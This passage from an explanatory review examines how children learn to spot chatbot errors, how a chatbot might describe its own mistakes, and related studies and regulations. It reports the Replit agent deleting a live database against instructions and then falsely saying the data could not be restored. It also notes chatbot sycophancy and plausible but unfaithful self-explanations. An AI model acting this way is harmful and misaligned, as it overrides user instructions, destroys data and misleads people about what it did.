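| Ask the question again | An answer that changes each time | The same wrong answer every time |
| Compare the explanation with the answer | "Phobos and Deimos orbit Mars, so it has one moon" | An explanation that leaves out Deimos |
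| Work out the answer first | A wrong sum or puzzle | Anything the child can't work out |
| Look somewhere else | A wrong fact | A mistake that both sources share |

Some of these checks may become less useful as machines improve. Asking again and reading the explanation work best when a machine is inconsistent or muddled. A better machine may be wrong less often, but it may repeat the same wrong answer each time and support it with a sensible-looking argument. Children can also work the answer out themselves or look elsewhere, which doesn't depend on the machine's faults but takes more effort and knowledge.

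Children get better at choosing how to check a claim as they get older. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* describes earlier research in which 4- to 7-year-olds tested surprising claims, such as which of five Russian dolls was the heaviest. The older the children were, the more their tests targeted the claim itself. The paper itself found that children who could explain why they believed a claim suggested better ways to test it. It may therefore help to ask a child who is about to copy down a chatbot's answer, "Why do you think that's right?"

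### Planting errors on purpose

When a machine rarely makes obvious mistakes, a teacher or designer can add some. Ozturk and colleagues did this in workshops where 8- to 18-year-olds built chatbots. The learners wrote each bot's purpose and rules, and set how confident, formal, assertive and open about its limits it should sound. They weren't told that a second AI model graded these instructions. If the instructions were unclear, vague or inconsistent, the system rewrote the bot's replies to be fluent but wrong. The errors stopped once the instructions improved.

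This guaranteed that learners would meet convincing errors, but it also built in the explanation that the user had given poor instructions. Real chatbots make mistakes even when the instructions are clear.

One middle-school pupil noticed that the bot was "hallucinating a lot" (making things up) and added a rule telling it to double-check its information. The pupil said this "helped a lot" and pointed out that the bot's displayed reasoning now mentioned double-checking. The rule may have made the bot more careful, or it may just have received a better grade, which switched off the planted errors. The pupil had investigated sensibly but had no way to tell which had happened.

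The learners' settings show what they thought a trustworthy bot should sound like. On a scale from 1 to 3, confidence averaged 2.68 for bots built by elementary pupils, 2.62 for those built by middle-schoolers aged 10 to 13, and 2.29 for those built by high-schoolers. High-schoolers also set their bots to be more open about their limits. Middle- and high-school students reported being more aware of AI's mistakes after the workshops. Many middle-schoolers therefore knew that AI can be wrong but still made their bots sound very sure.

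The deliberately wrong bots that some pupils called trustworthy were fairly common among middle-schoolers' hobby projects. Of the 34 hobby bots, 5 had instructions to give wrong answers and another 5 to give nonsense. One pupil set a wrong bot's confidence and assertiveness high so that it would insist it was right, but gave an academic bot medium confidence so that it would accept corrections. This pupil understood that a wrong answer can sound confident. Building a misleading bot might teach children this, though nobody has tested whether it makes them more careful with other people's bots.

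The differences between age groups are only suggestive. The elementary pupils took part in a summer school programme, the middle-schoolers in a two-day camp and the high-schoolers in an online course. Their activities and some of the software also differed. There was no comparison group without the planted errors.

In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a biology game and recorded how children responded. The child read a card and made a judgement, and then an AI character offered a partly wrong suggestion. The child could accept it, question it or look for evidence. The character sounded like a partner ("Let's take a look together"), a tool or a mixture of the two.

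Liu and colleagues ran this pilot with 12 children aged 8 to 10, and only 11 sessions were usable. One child accepted the suggestion, five questioned it and three looked for evidence. All four children with the partner-like character questioned it, while two with the tool-like character looked for evidence. The counts for the tool-like and mixed groups don't match the four children the researchers say they assigned to each, so the comparison can't show which style is better. Offering "question" and "seek evidence" as choices also hinted that the suggestion might be wrong. Because every suggestion contained an error, a child who distrusted everything would have seemed excellent at checking.

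### Programming and training a machine

Children can also learn about a machine's errors by programming the machine themselves. In *Learning Affects Trust*, Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues (2022) taught children and parents from several countries to program Amazon's Alexa over two days on Zoom. The 27 children who completed the first survey were 14 years old on average. Participants wrote programs such as a carbon footprint calculator by deciding which requests Alexa should recognise and how it should reply.

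About a quarter of the written answers reported a change in trust, most commonly because the participant had learned where the information comes from. But participants from countries such as the United States and Singapore rated Alexa as less competent after programming it, while people who had never studied AI rated it as more dependable. Overall, participants came to see such assistants as slightly more like friends than co-workers, so programming an assistant doesn't necessarily make it seem less sociable. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022) reports that 67% of children's answers described a changed view of the agent after programming.

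Van Brummelen and colleagues summarise an earlier study that used the same programming tool and found no reliable change in how trustworthy students considered Alexa. They also mention a course on the social effects of robots after which children trusted robots less. Programming seems to make people reconsider a machine without pushing their trust in any one direction. That would be fine if each person's trust had moved closer to Alexa's real accuracy, but nobody measured this.

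What children learn also depends on the kind of machine they build. A child who types in Alexa's replies learns that a wrong reply is the programmer's fault and that one correction fixes it. This supports the deductive model of AI, which describes chatbots poorly.

Training a machine with examples comes closer to letting children investigate errors. Ozturk and colleagues describe a study by Druga and Ko in which children trained their own models and used them in programs. Afterwards, the children were more sceptical of what devices can do and gave more of the responsibility to the people who program them.

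Children may still assume that a machine has already had most of its training. In *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (2024), children designed machines that they would teach with examples, but they all expected the machines to come with some training. The problem they most often predicted was too little of this earlier training. This theory is sensible, but it suggests that more examples will fix any mistake, and a child using a finished chatbot can't supply them.

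### From visible errors to invisible ones

Most of these activities lacked a control group, so it's hard to know whether children learned more from them than they would have from just being told that AI makes mistakes. There is some evidence against just telling them. Puppart and Aru tested a text about ChatGPT's limits and found that it didn't reliably reduce overreliance and that it increased underreliance. Students who had read it rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19% in the control group. There were only 36 students, but the result fits an experiment outside child psychology described by TRR 318, a research programme at Paderborn University. Participants classified shapes with the help of an AI whose advice got worse, and urging them to be sceptical tended to make them perform worse.

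Practice gave better results in a workshop for 13- to 15-year-olds by Clerc and colleagues. For two hours, pupils discussed faulty answers, predicted whether a question to a chatbot would get a good reply, tried it and improved the question. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had missed the workshop solved science problems with a chatbot. They could use a suggested question for each problem, but half of the suggestions left out important details.

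Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor questions, compared with 67% in the control group. After using a poor question, they asked the chatbot a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. They accepted good questions about as often as the control group did, so they hadn't become suspicious of every question. Their final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

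The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. The pupils practised dealing with incomplete answers, which a reader can often recognise by comparing them with the question. Clerc and colleagues did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources or test whether they could, so both groups might have accepted an answer that was complete and relevant but false.

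A child may notice an error and still not change what she does. In *Trust issues*, a study of adolescents and online sources, young people who could identify which of two webpages contained errors of meaning still chose the accurate page no more often than chance. In *The Quest for Truth*, children heard a surprising false claim from an adult and could test it. Of those who tested it and saw that it was wrong, 29% or 43% still endorsed it, depending on which kind of experimenter they had met. Some may have agreed out of politeness, which is less likely to matter with a chatbot.

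A child who laughs at a wrong grid can see the correct one beside it, but she won't have a correct version beside her when she reads a false paragraph about the French Revolution. To benefit from the earlier experience, she has to remember that the machine can be wrong, suspect that it might be wrong this time and know where to look. The zorpie experiment suggests that even young children can carry doubt from one subject to another within a few minutes, but in that experiment the tablet showed them where to tap.

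## How a system should describe its own mistake

When a chatbot corrects a mistake, it can also tell the child how to check its other answers. Suppose it has told a girl that the Great Fire of London was in 1665, and she objects. The evidence so far supports a reply something like this:

"You're right. The Great Fire of London was in 1666, not 1665. This chatbot can get dates wrong even when it sounds sure. Before you use another date it gives you, check your history book or ask your teacher."

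The reply corrects the date, warns her where the same error is likely and suggests a check. It leaves out the cause, because nobody knows it, and makes no claim about feelings. Nobody has tested this wording with children. The evidence for each part comes from separate experiments, many of which involved adults, robots or puppets.

### What to include

The strongest case is for including the correction, because a child who doesn't know that an answer was wrong will overestimate the chatbot's accuracy, however sensibly she reasons. There is less direct evidence for it. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, naming and fixing an error did no better than a vague admission, but the participants were adults who could see the misplaced piece for themselves. A child can't see what is wrong with "1665", so "something may have gone wrong" would be much less useful to her.

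A correction can also be wrong, especially if the child asked for it. UNICEF's *Beyond algorithms* warns that chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and agree with them too readily. They might give up a correct date because a child objected to it. A chatbot should therefore check the date against a source before it says "you're right". If it can't, it should tell the child that it isn't sure which date is correct and that she needs to look it up.

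There is a good argument for the warning about similar errors, but little direct evidence. The warning has to be specific, because general warnings may just make people suspicious, as they seemed to in Puppart and Aru's experiment.

A system's warning should name the kind of question it often gets wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of famous dates wrong and 25% of dates in local history. A child who distrusts all its dates will doubt 49 right answers for every wrong one when she asks about famous events. If she distrusts only the local history dates, she will doubt 3 right answers for every wrong one, so looking them up is much more worthwhile.

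The company must test the chatbot to get these figures, because a chatbot's stated confidence can be a poor guide to where it fails. It must also repeat the tests for each new version, since what people learn about AI's mistakes goes out of date. Without such figures, an honest warning can't be much more specific than "this chatbot can get dates wrong."

The best evidence for suggesting that children check comes from the zorpie experiment, but nobody told those children to check, and checking took only one tap. A child who has to find a history book may not bother. The chatbot could link to the right paragraph of an encyclopedia, which would make checking nearly as easy as it was in the experiment. The link would have to come from an independent source, because the chatbot might choose a page that supports its mistake.

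The suggestion will probably lose its effect if it follows every answer. It is most useful after an error and before the kind of answer the chatbot often gets wrong.

### How friendly to be

An apology should be short, if the chatbot apologises at all. In Flanagan and colleagues' guessing game, the robot's "I am so sorry" had no proven advantage over "oops".

There is a reasonable case for a friendly tone. Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?* that children may abandon an AI tool after a single error, even when it is helping them learn. A formal tone can also be wrong for a young child. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes toys that misread emotions or respond inappropriately, which may leave a child without comfort. One toy ended its reply with "Let me know how you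 would like to proceed."

The case against warmth is that it may preserve more trust than the machine's accuracy justifies. Trust can survive a machine's mistakes even without much warmth. *Honest machines?* describes an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided adults during what seemed to be a fire. Every participant followed it, although half had just watched it navigate badly. The review also suggests that machines for young children might need fewer social features, because young children respond to such features so readily.

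How warmly a system should describe its mistakes depends on how often it is right. A designer who doesn't know its accuracy has no good reason to use a warm tone to keep children's trust.

A reply can be friendly without describing the machine's feelings. "You were right to question that date" is pleasant to hear and shows the child that her judgement was good. "I feel terrible" gives her no useful information and may make her think she has upset the chatbot.

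The evidence against having a system claim feelings is indirect. Van Straten and colleagues found that telling children a robot had no mind lowered their trust in it, but they did not find that the children's trust became more accurate. A system should avoid such claims mainly because nobody can show they are true. Nobody can show that claims about its intentions are true either, such as "I was only trying to help". A promise to be more careful is misleading if nothing in the system has changed.

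Some researchers, including Gökçe Şahin, writing for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, go further and suggest that chatbots regularly remind children they are using a tool. But Şahin also cites Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's paper *Reminders that chatbots are not human can be risky*. A correction doesn't have to settle that dispute, because it can leave out feelings without saying that the chatbot has none.

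### Why the cause is the hard part

Suppose the girl asks, "Why did you say 1665?" The chatbot might reply that it mixed up the fire with the Great Plague, which struck London in 1665. This sounds likely and could be true, but the chatbot produced the explanation the same way it produced the wrong date, by generating text that fits the conversation. It normally has no record of its own computation to look up.

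Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, and *plausible* if it merely sounds convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to come from real introspection. A model can give a coherent but misleading justification for a wrong answer. It can also give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, so the girl might hear a different cause if she asked "why?" a second time.

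There is also evidence that these explanations contain real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models could predict another model's behavior more accurately when given that model's explanations of its decisions. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

This is a worthwhile improvement, but most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. An explanation can also describe a model's general behavior accurately and still be wrong about one error. For example, "I sometimes confuse events that happened close together" might help someone predict the chatbot's answers, even if something else produced "1665".

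Training can make a model's explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that nobody has access to a model's truly faithful explanations to use as training examples, so the study built one-word explanations from words that had measurably influenced the model's answer. Even these one-word explanations required tests of the model's behaviour, which a chatbot doesn't run when a child asks why it was wrong.

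A model can also explain its errors well and keep making them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six language models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

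DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. Yet in the basic version of the task, it was the least accurate of the six models, at 23% (guessing would give 33%), and the most confident, at 88% on average.

The stereotype explanation may well have been correct, but each session was independent, so what the model wrote in one couldn't help it in the next. A child who hears "I relied on a stereotype" from a friend can reasonably expect the friend to be more careful tomorrow, but she can't expect that of a chatbot in a new conversation. Lee used only three texts on one topic and found the stereotype explanations by searching for the word, so the exact figures may not apply to other tasks.

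Emotional explanations are harder still to verify. In July 2025, a software agent made by Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, despite an instruction to change nothing. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent blamed the deletion partly on panicking when some queries came back empty, and called it "a catastrophic failure on my part." A report in the AI Incident Database also quotes the agent using the word "panicked".

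Replit treated the failure as a missing safeguard. It separated the databases that developers experiment with from the live ones and improved its system for restoring data. A person who panicked might do better after a rest, but nothing in the published account shows that anything like panic caused the deletion.

The agent had also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin, an experienced software entrepreneur, believed this at first. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged it if he had known what he knew by then. A nine-year-old is much less able to question such an explanation.

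A system should therefore state a cause only when there is evidence for it outside the model's own account. A voice assistant can show that it transcribed "Bali" as "Mali", and search software can record that a web page failed to load. The software can then take the cause from the record instead of asking the model for one. When a model gets the date of the Great Fire wrong, there is usually no such record, so the accurate explanation is "we don't know why it gave the wrong year".

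The explanation "Chatbots write likely-sounding text, and it is sometimes false" is true and may be worth teaching, but it explains why such errors happen in general, not why this one did. The system should also suggest checking what it says, because people may rely on a machine too much once they feel they understand its errors, as the soldier-spotting experiment showed with adults.

### One wrong date, described in five ways

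The table shows how children of different ages might interpret five descriptions of the same error. "Tested" means an experiment found a similar reaction in children of about that age, though to a robot or puppet. The other predictions are inferences from related research.

| The chatbot's description | Age 5 | Age 8 | Age 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oops, I made a mistake. It was 1666." | It was an accident, so give it another chance. Tested with a robot | It was an accident, so the next date is probably right. Inferred | That's just what chatbots say. Inferred |
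| "I'm so sorry, I feel terrible! It was 1666." | It's sad. Inferred | It means it and will be more careful. Inferred | It's only being polite. Inferred |
| "I didn't have that information. It was 1666." | It couldn't have known, so believe it next time. Tested with puppets | Somebody forgot to put the date in. Inferred | That's odd, because the date is centuries old. Inferred |
| "I mixed it up with the plague. It was 1666." | It got muddled. Inferred | It knows a lot of history and slipped once. Inferred | That makes sense, so its other dates are probably fine. Inferred |
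| "It was 1666, not 1665. This chatbot can get dates wrong, so check them in a book." | Ask a grown-up. Inferred | Check its dates, but believe it about volcanoes. Inferred | It can be wrong, but checking is a chore. Inferred |

Only two of the 15 predictions have any direct support, and both should be treated with caution because children in the guessing game mostly forgave only the robot's first "oops", and children in the puppet games could see for themselves that the excuse was true.

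Some of the inferences about the children's responses are weaker than others. The 8-year-old's response to "I'm so sorry" is inferred from a rather uncertain result with 6- and 7-year-olds. The inference about her response to the missing information assumes she has a deductive model of AI. The 13-year-old's response to the plague explanation is inferred from results with college students who were looking for camouflaged soldiers.

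The third description is a false excuse, because the date of the Great Fire is in many books and websites that a chatbot could have learned from. The 13-year-old has the best chance of noticing this. The fourth description may be the most persuasive to older children, because it includes a correct fact about the plague. That fact shows that the chatbot has learned something about the period, but not that it can tell its right dates from its wrong ones.

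The last description has problems too. A 5-year-old may have little idea what 1666 means or how to look it up, so a product for that age should tell her to show the answer to an adult. An 8-year-old may take a warning about dates to mean that everything else is reliable. A 13-year-old may understand the warning and still copy the next date into her homework.

### What companies and governments ask for

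Current rules and guidance cover human-like language more fully than correcting mistakes. The most detailed are in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards for products used in schools in England, updated in January 2026. Under these standards, products should not imply that they have emotions, consciousness or personhood. They should avoid phrases like "I think" and describe what the system does instead, for example "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". The standards allow exceptions for short, clearly marked role play, such as language practice.

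By these standards, "I feel terrible" would be unacceptable in a school product, and even "I made a mistake" fits poorly with the advice about "I". "This chatbot gave the wrong date" avoids the problem. Removing "I" from error messages is a sensible precaution, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes how much children rely on a chatbot.

Other parts of the standards address reliance more directly. Products should not mislead users, show "absolute, or unjustified confidence", or use phrases like "You can trust me". They should also ask learners to attempt a problem before showing them a full solution, so that a child has her own answer to compare with the machine's.

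In the United States, the new rules come mainly from states. A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with minors, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, citing the Associated Press, reports in *Нью-Йорк ухвалив закон про захист дітей від чат-ботів* (2026) that chatbots must not give the impression of having their own emotions or thoughts.

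InternetUA also mentions a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum who thinks the law's broad wording could make it hard to tell ordinary conversational responsiveness from a violation. For example, "Sorry about that" is a routine courtesy and "I'm so sorry, I feel terrible" describes an emotion, but "I'm so sorry" falls somewhere between them. A developer who wants to be safe can have the system correct the date without apologizing.

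California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that chatbot operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone, including adults.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool". In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, summarised in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). One of the four main commitments is to "be transparent by setting clear expectations". The announcement applies this mostly to safety, such as conversations about self-harm or secrets, and gives no wording for describing a factual error.

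According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI has since August 2026 automatically moved users into a teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A nine-year-old who uses ChatGPT anyway may therefore get replies written for teenagers. The table suggests that the same description of a mistake could mean quite different things to a nine-year-old and a teenager.

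UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* includes transparency, explainability and accountability among its ten requirements for child-centred AI. In UNICEF's *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, an interviewee says that chatbots can give false information with apparent confidence, and that technical improvements can't eliminate this entirely. Even much better products will therefore need error messages.

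A demand for explainability could backfire if companies responded by having chatbots give a reason for every error, since many of the reasons children heard would be unverified. Companies could help children more by publishing how often their chatbots get different kinds of questions wrong and basing warnings on those figures.

### Why a trust questionnaire would not be enough

The obvious way to compare error messages is to ask children afterwards how much they trust the chatbot. Ragone and colleagues developed the K-AI Trust Questionnaire for this with children aged 9 to 11 at one Italian primary school. They began with 289 children and an adult scale about trust in technology. Many of its statements, such as "My tendency to trust computers is high", were too abstract for children, so they wrote more concrete questions and tested these with 85 of the pupils.

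The final version has nine questions, each with five possible answers. They ask, for example, whether systems like ChatGPT are useful, whether systems like Alexa or TikTok are safe, whether the child would rely on a computer for help, and whether intelligent systems can make mistakes. The average score was 3.03 out of 5.

The answers were reasonably consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.72 out of a possible 1. But a statistical model that treated seven of the questions as measures of a single kind of trust fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.84 on a common index of fit where researchers usually look for at least 0.90. Ragone and colleagues present the questionnaire as a first version that needs more work.

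The trust questionnaire would be useful in an experiment on error messages because it covers beliefs that measures of reliance don't, such as whether children think the system is safe. But it has no question about whether the chatbot's next answer will be right. "I don't know" also counts as 3 points, the middle of the scale, so a child with no opinion gets the same score as one with moderate trust.

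A good error message could even look ineffective when measured on a scale like this. In an earlier version, the researchers reversed the scoring of the question about mistakes, so a child who recognised that AI makes mistakes got a lower trust score. If a chatbot's message taught her that, her score would fall although her understanding had improved.

Children's general opinions are also a poor guide to what they do with a particular answer. When Ragone and colleagues asked children whether what a voice assistant says is always true, 17% said yes and about half said sometimes. A child who correctly says "sometimes" can still accept every wrong answer.

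In one stage of the research, the children asked ChatGPT maths questions aloud. Some got wrong answers, perhaps because of noise or how they phrased the question, and reacted with surprise, amusement or confusion. The researchers then collected the questionnaires but didn't give the children further answers to accept or reject. They recommend adding observation or trust games in future, because children may give the answers they think adults want and may misjudge their own trust.

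### The missing experiment

A direct test of error messages would vary only the explanation and measure reliance after a delay, on subjects that the explanation didn't mention. It could work like this:

1. Children aged 8 to 10 ask a simulated chatbot several questions, and it gets one date wrong. Every child sees the correct date, so that all the groups know about the error.
2. A computer randomly assigns each child to one of five groups. One group gets only the correction. The others also get "oops, I made a mistake", an apology, a short account of how chatbots produce text, or a warning about dates with a way to check them.
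3. A week later, the children ask the same chatbot about new topics such as volcanoes and animals. It gives six right answers and two wrong ones, all equally fluent.
4. For each answer, the child can accept it, reject it or look it up on another tablet, and then gives a final decision.
5. The researchers calculate overreliance from the wrong answers and underreliance from the right ones. They also record how often each child checked.
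6. Finally, the children say what they think the chatbot is like and why it made the original mistake. These questions come last because they could make children suspicious.

The researchers would first have to make sure children of this age don't already know the answers, since otherwise the experiment would partly measure general knowledge. The delay matters because a message might make children careful for five minutes but have no effect by the following week.

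The number of children depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose the correction alone leaves overreliance at 60%, and a better message lowers it to 40%. With one wrong answer per child, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97.

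The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, while 0.5 is the average of the two rates.

A message's harm can be harder to detect than its benefit. If the message also raised underreliance from 15% to 25%, then by the same calculation, detecting that increase would require 250 children per group, with each child judging one right answer. An experiment with 97 per group could easily find that the message reduced overreliance but miss that it also made children reject more right answers.

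Giving each child several answers reduces the number of children needed, but each extra answer adds less information than an extra child would, because a trusting child will tend to accept most of the answers. If *m* is the number of scored answers and *r* is the correlation between one child's responses, the number of children needed is multiplied by (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) ÷ *m*. With a correlation of 0.3, the researchers would need about 64 children per group for the two wrong answers and about 105 for the six right ones. If a tenth of the children didn't come back after a week, the researchers would need to recruit about 117 per group, or 585 altogether, and somewhat more because they would be comparing several messages at once.

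This experiment is large for research on children and robots, but the chatbot can run on ordinary school tablets, so several schools could share the work. Afterwards, an adult should go through the wrong answers with each child to correct any false beliefs about volcanoes.
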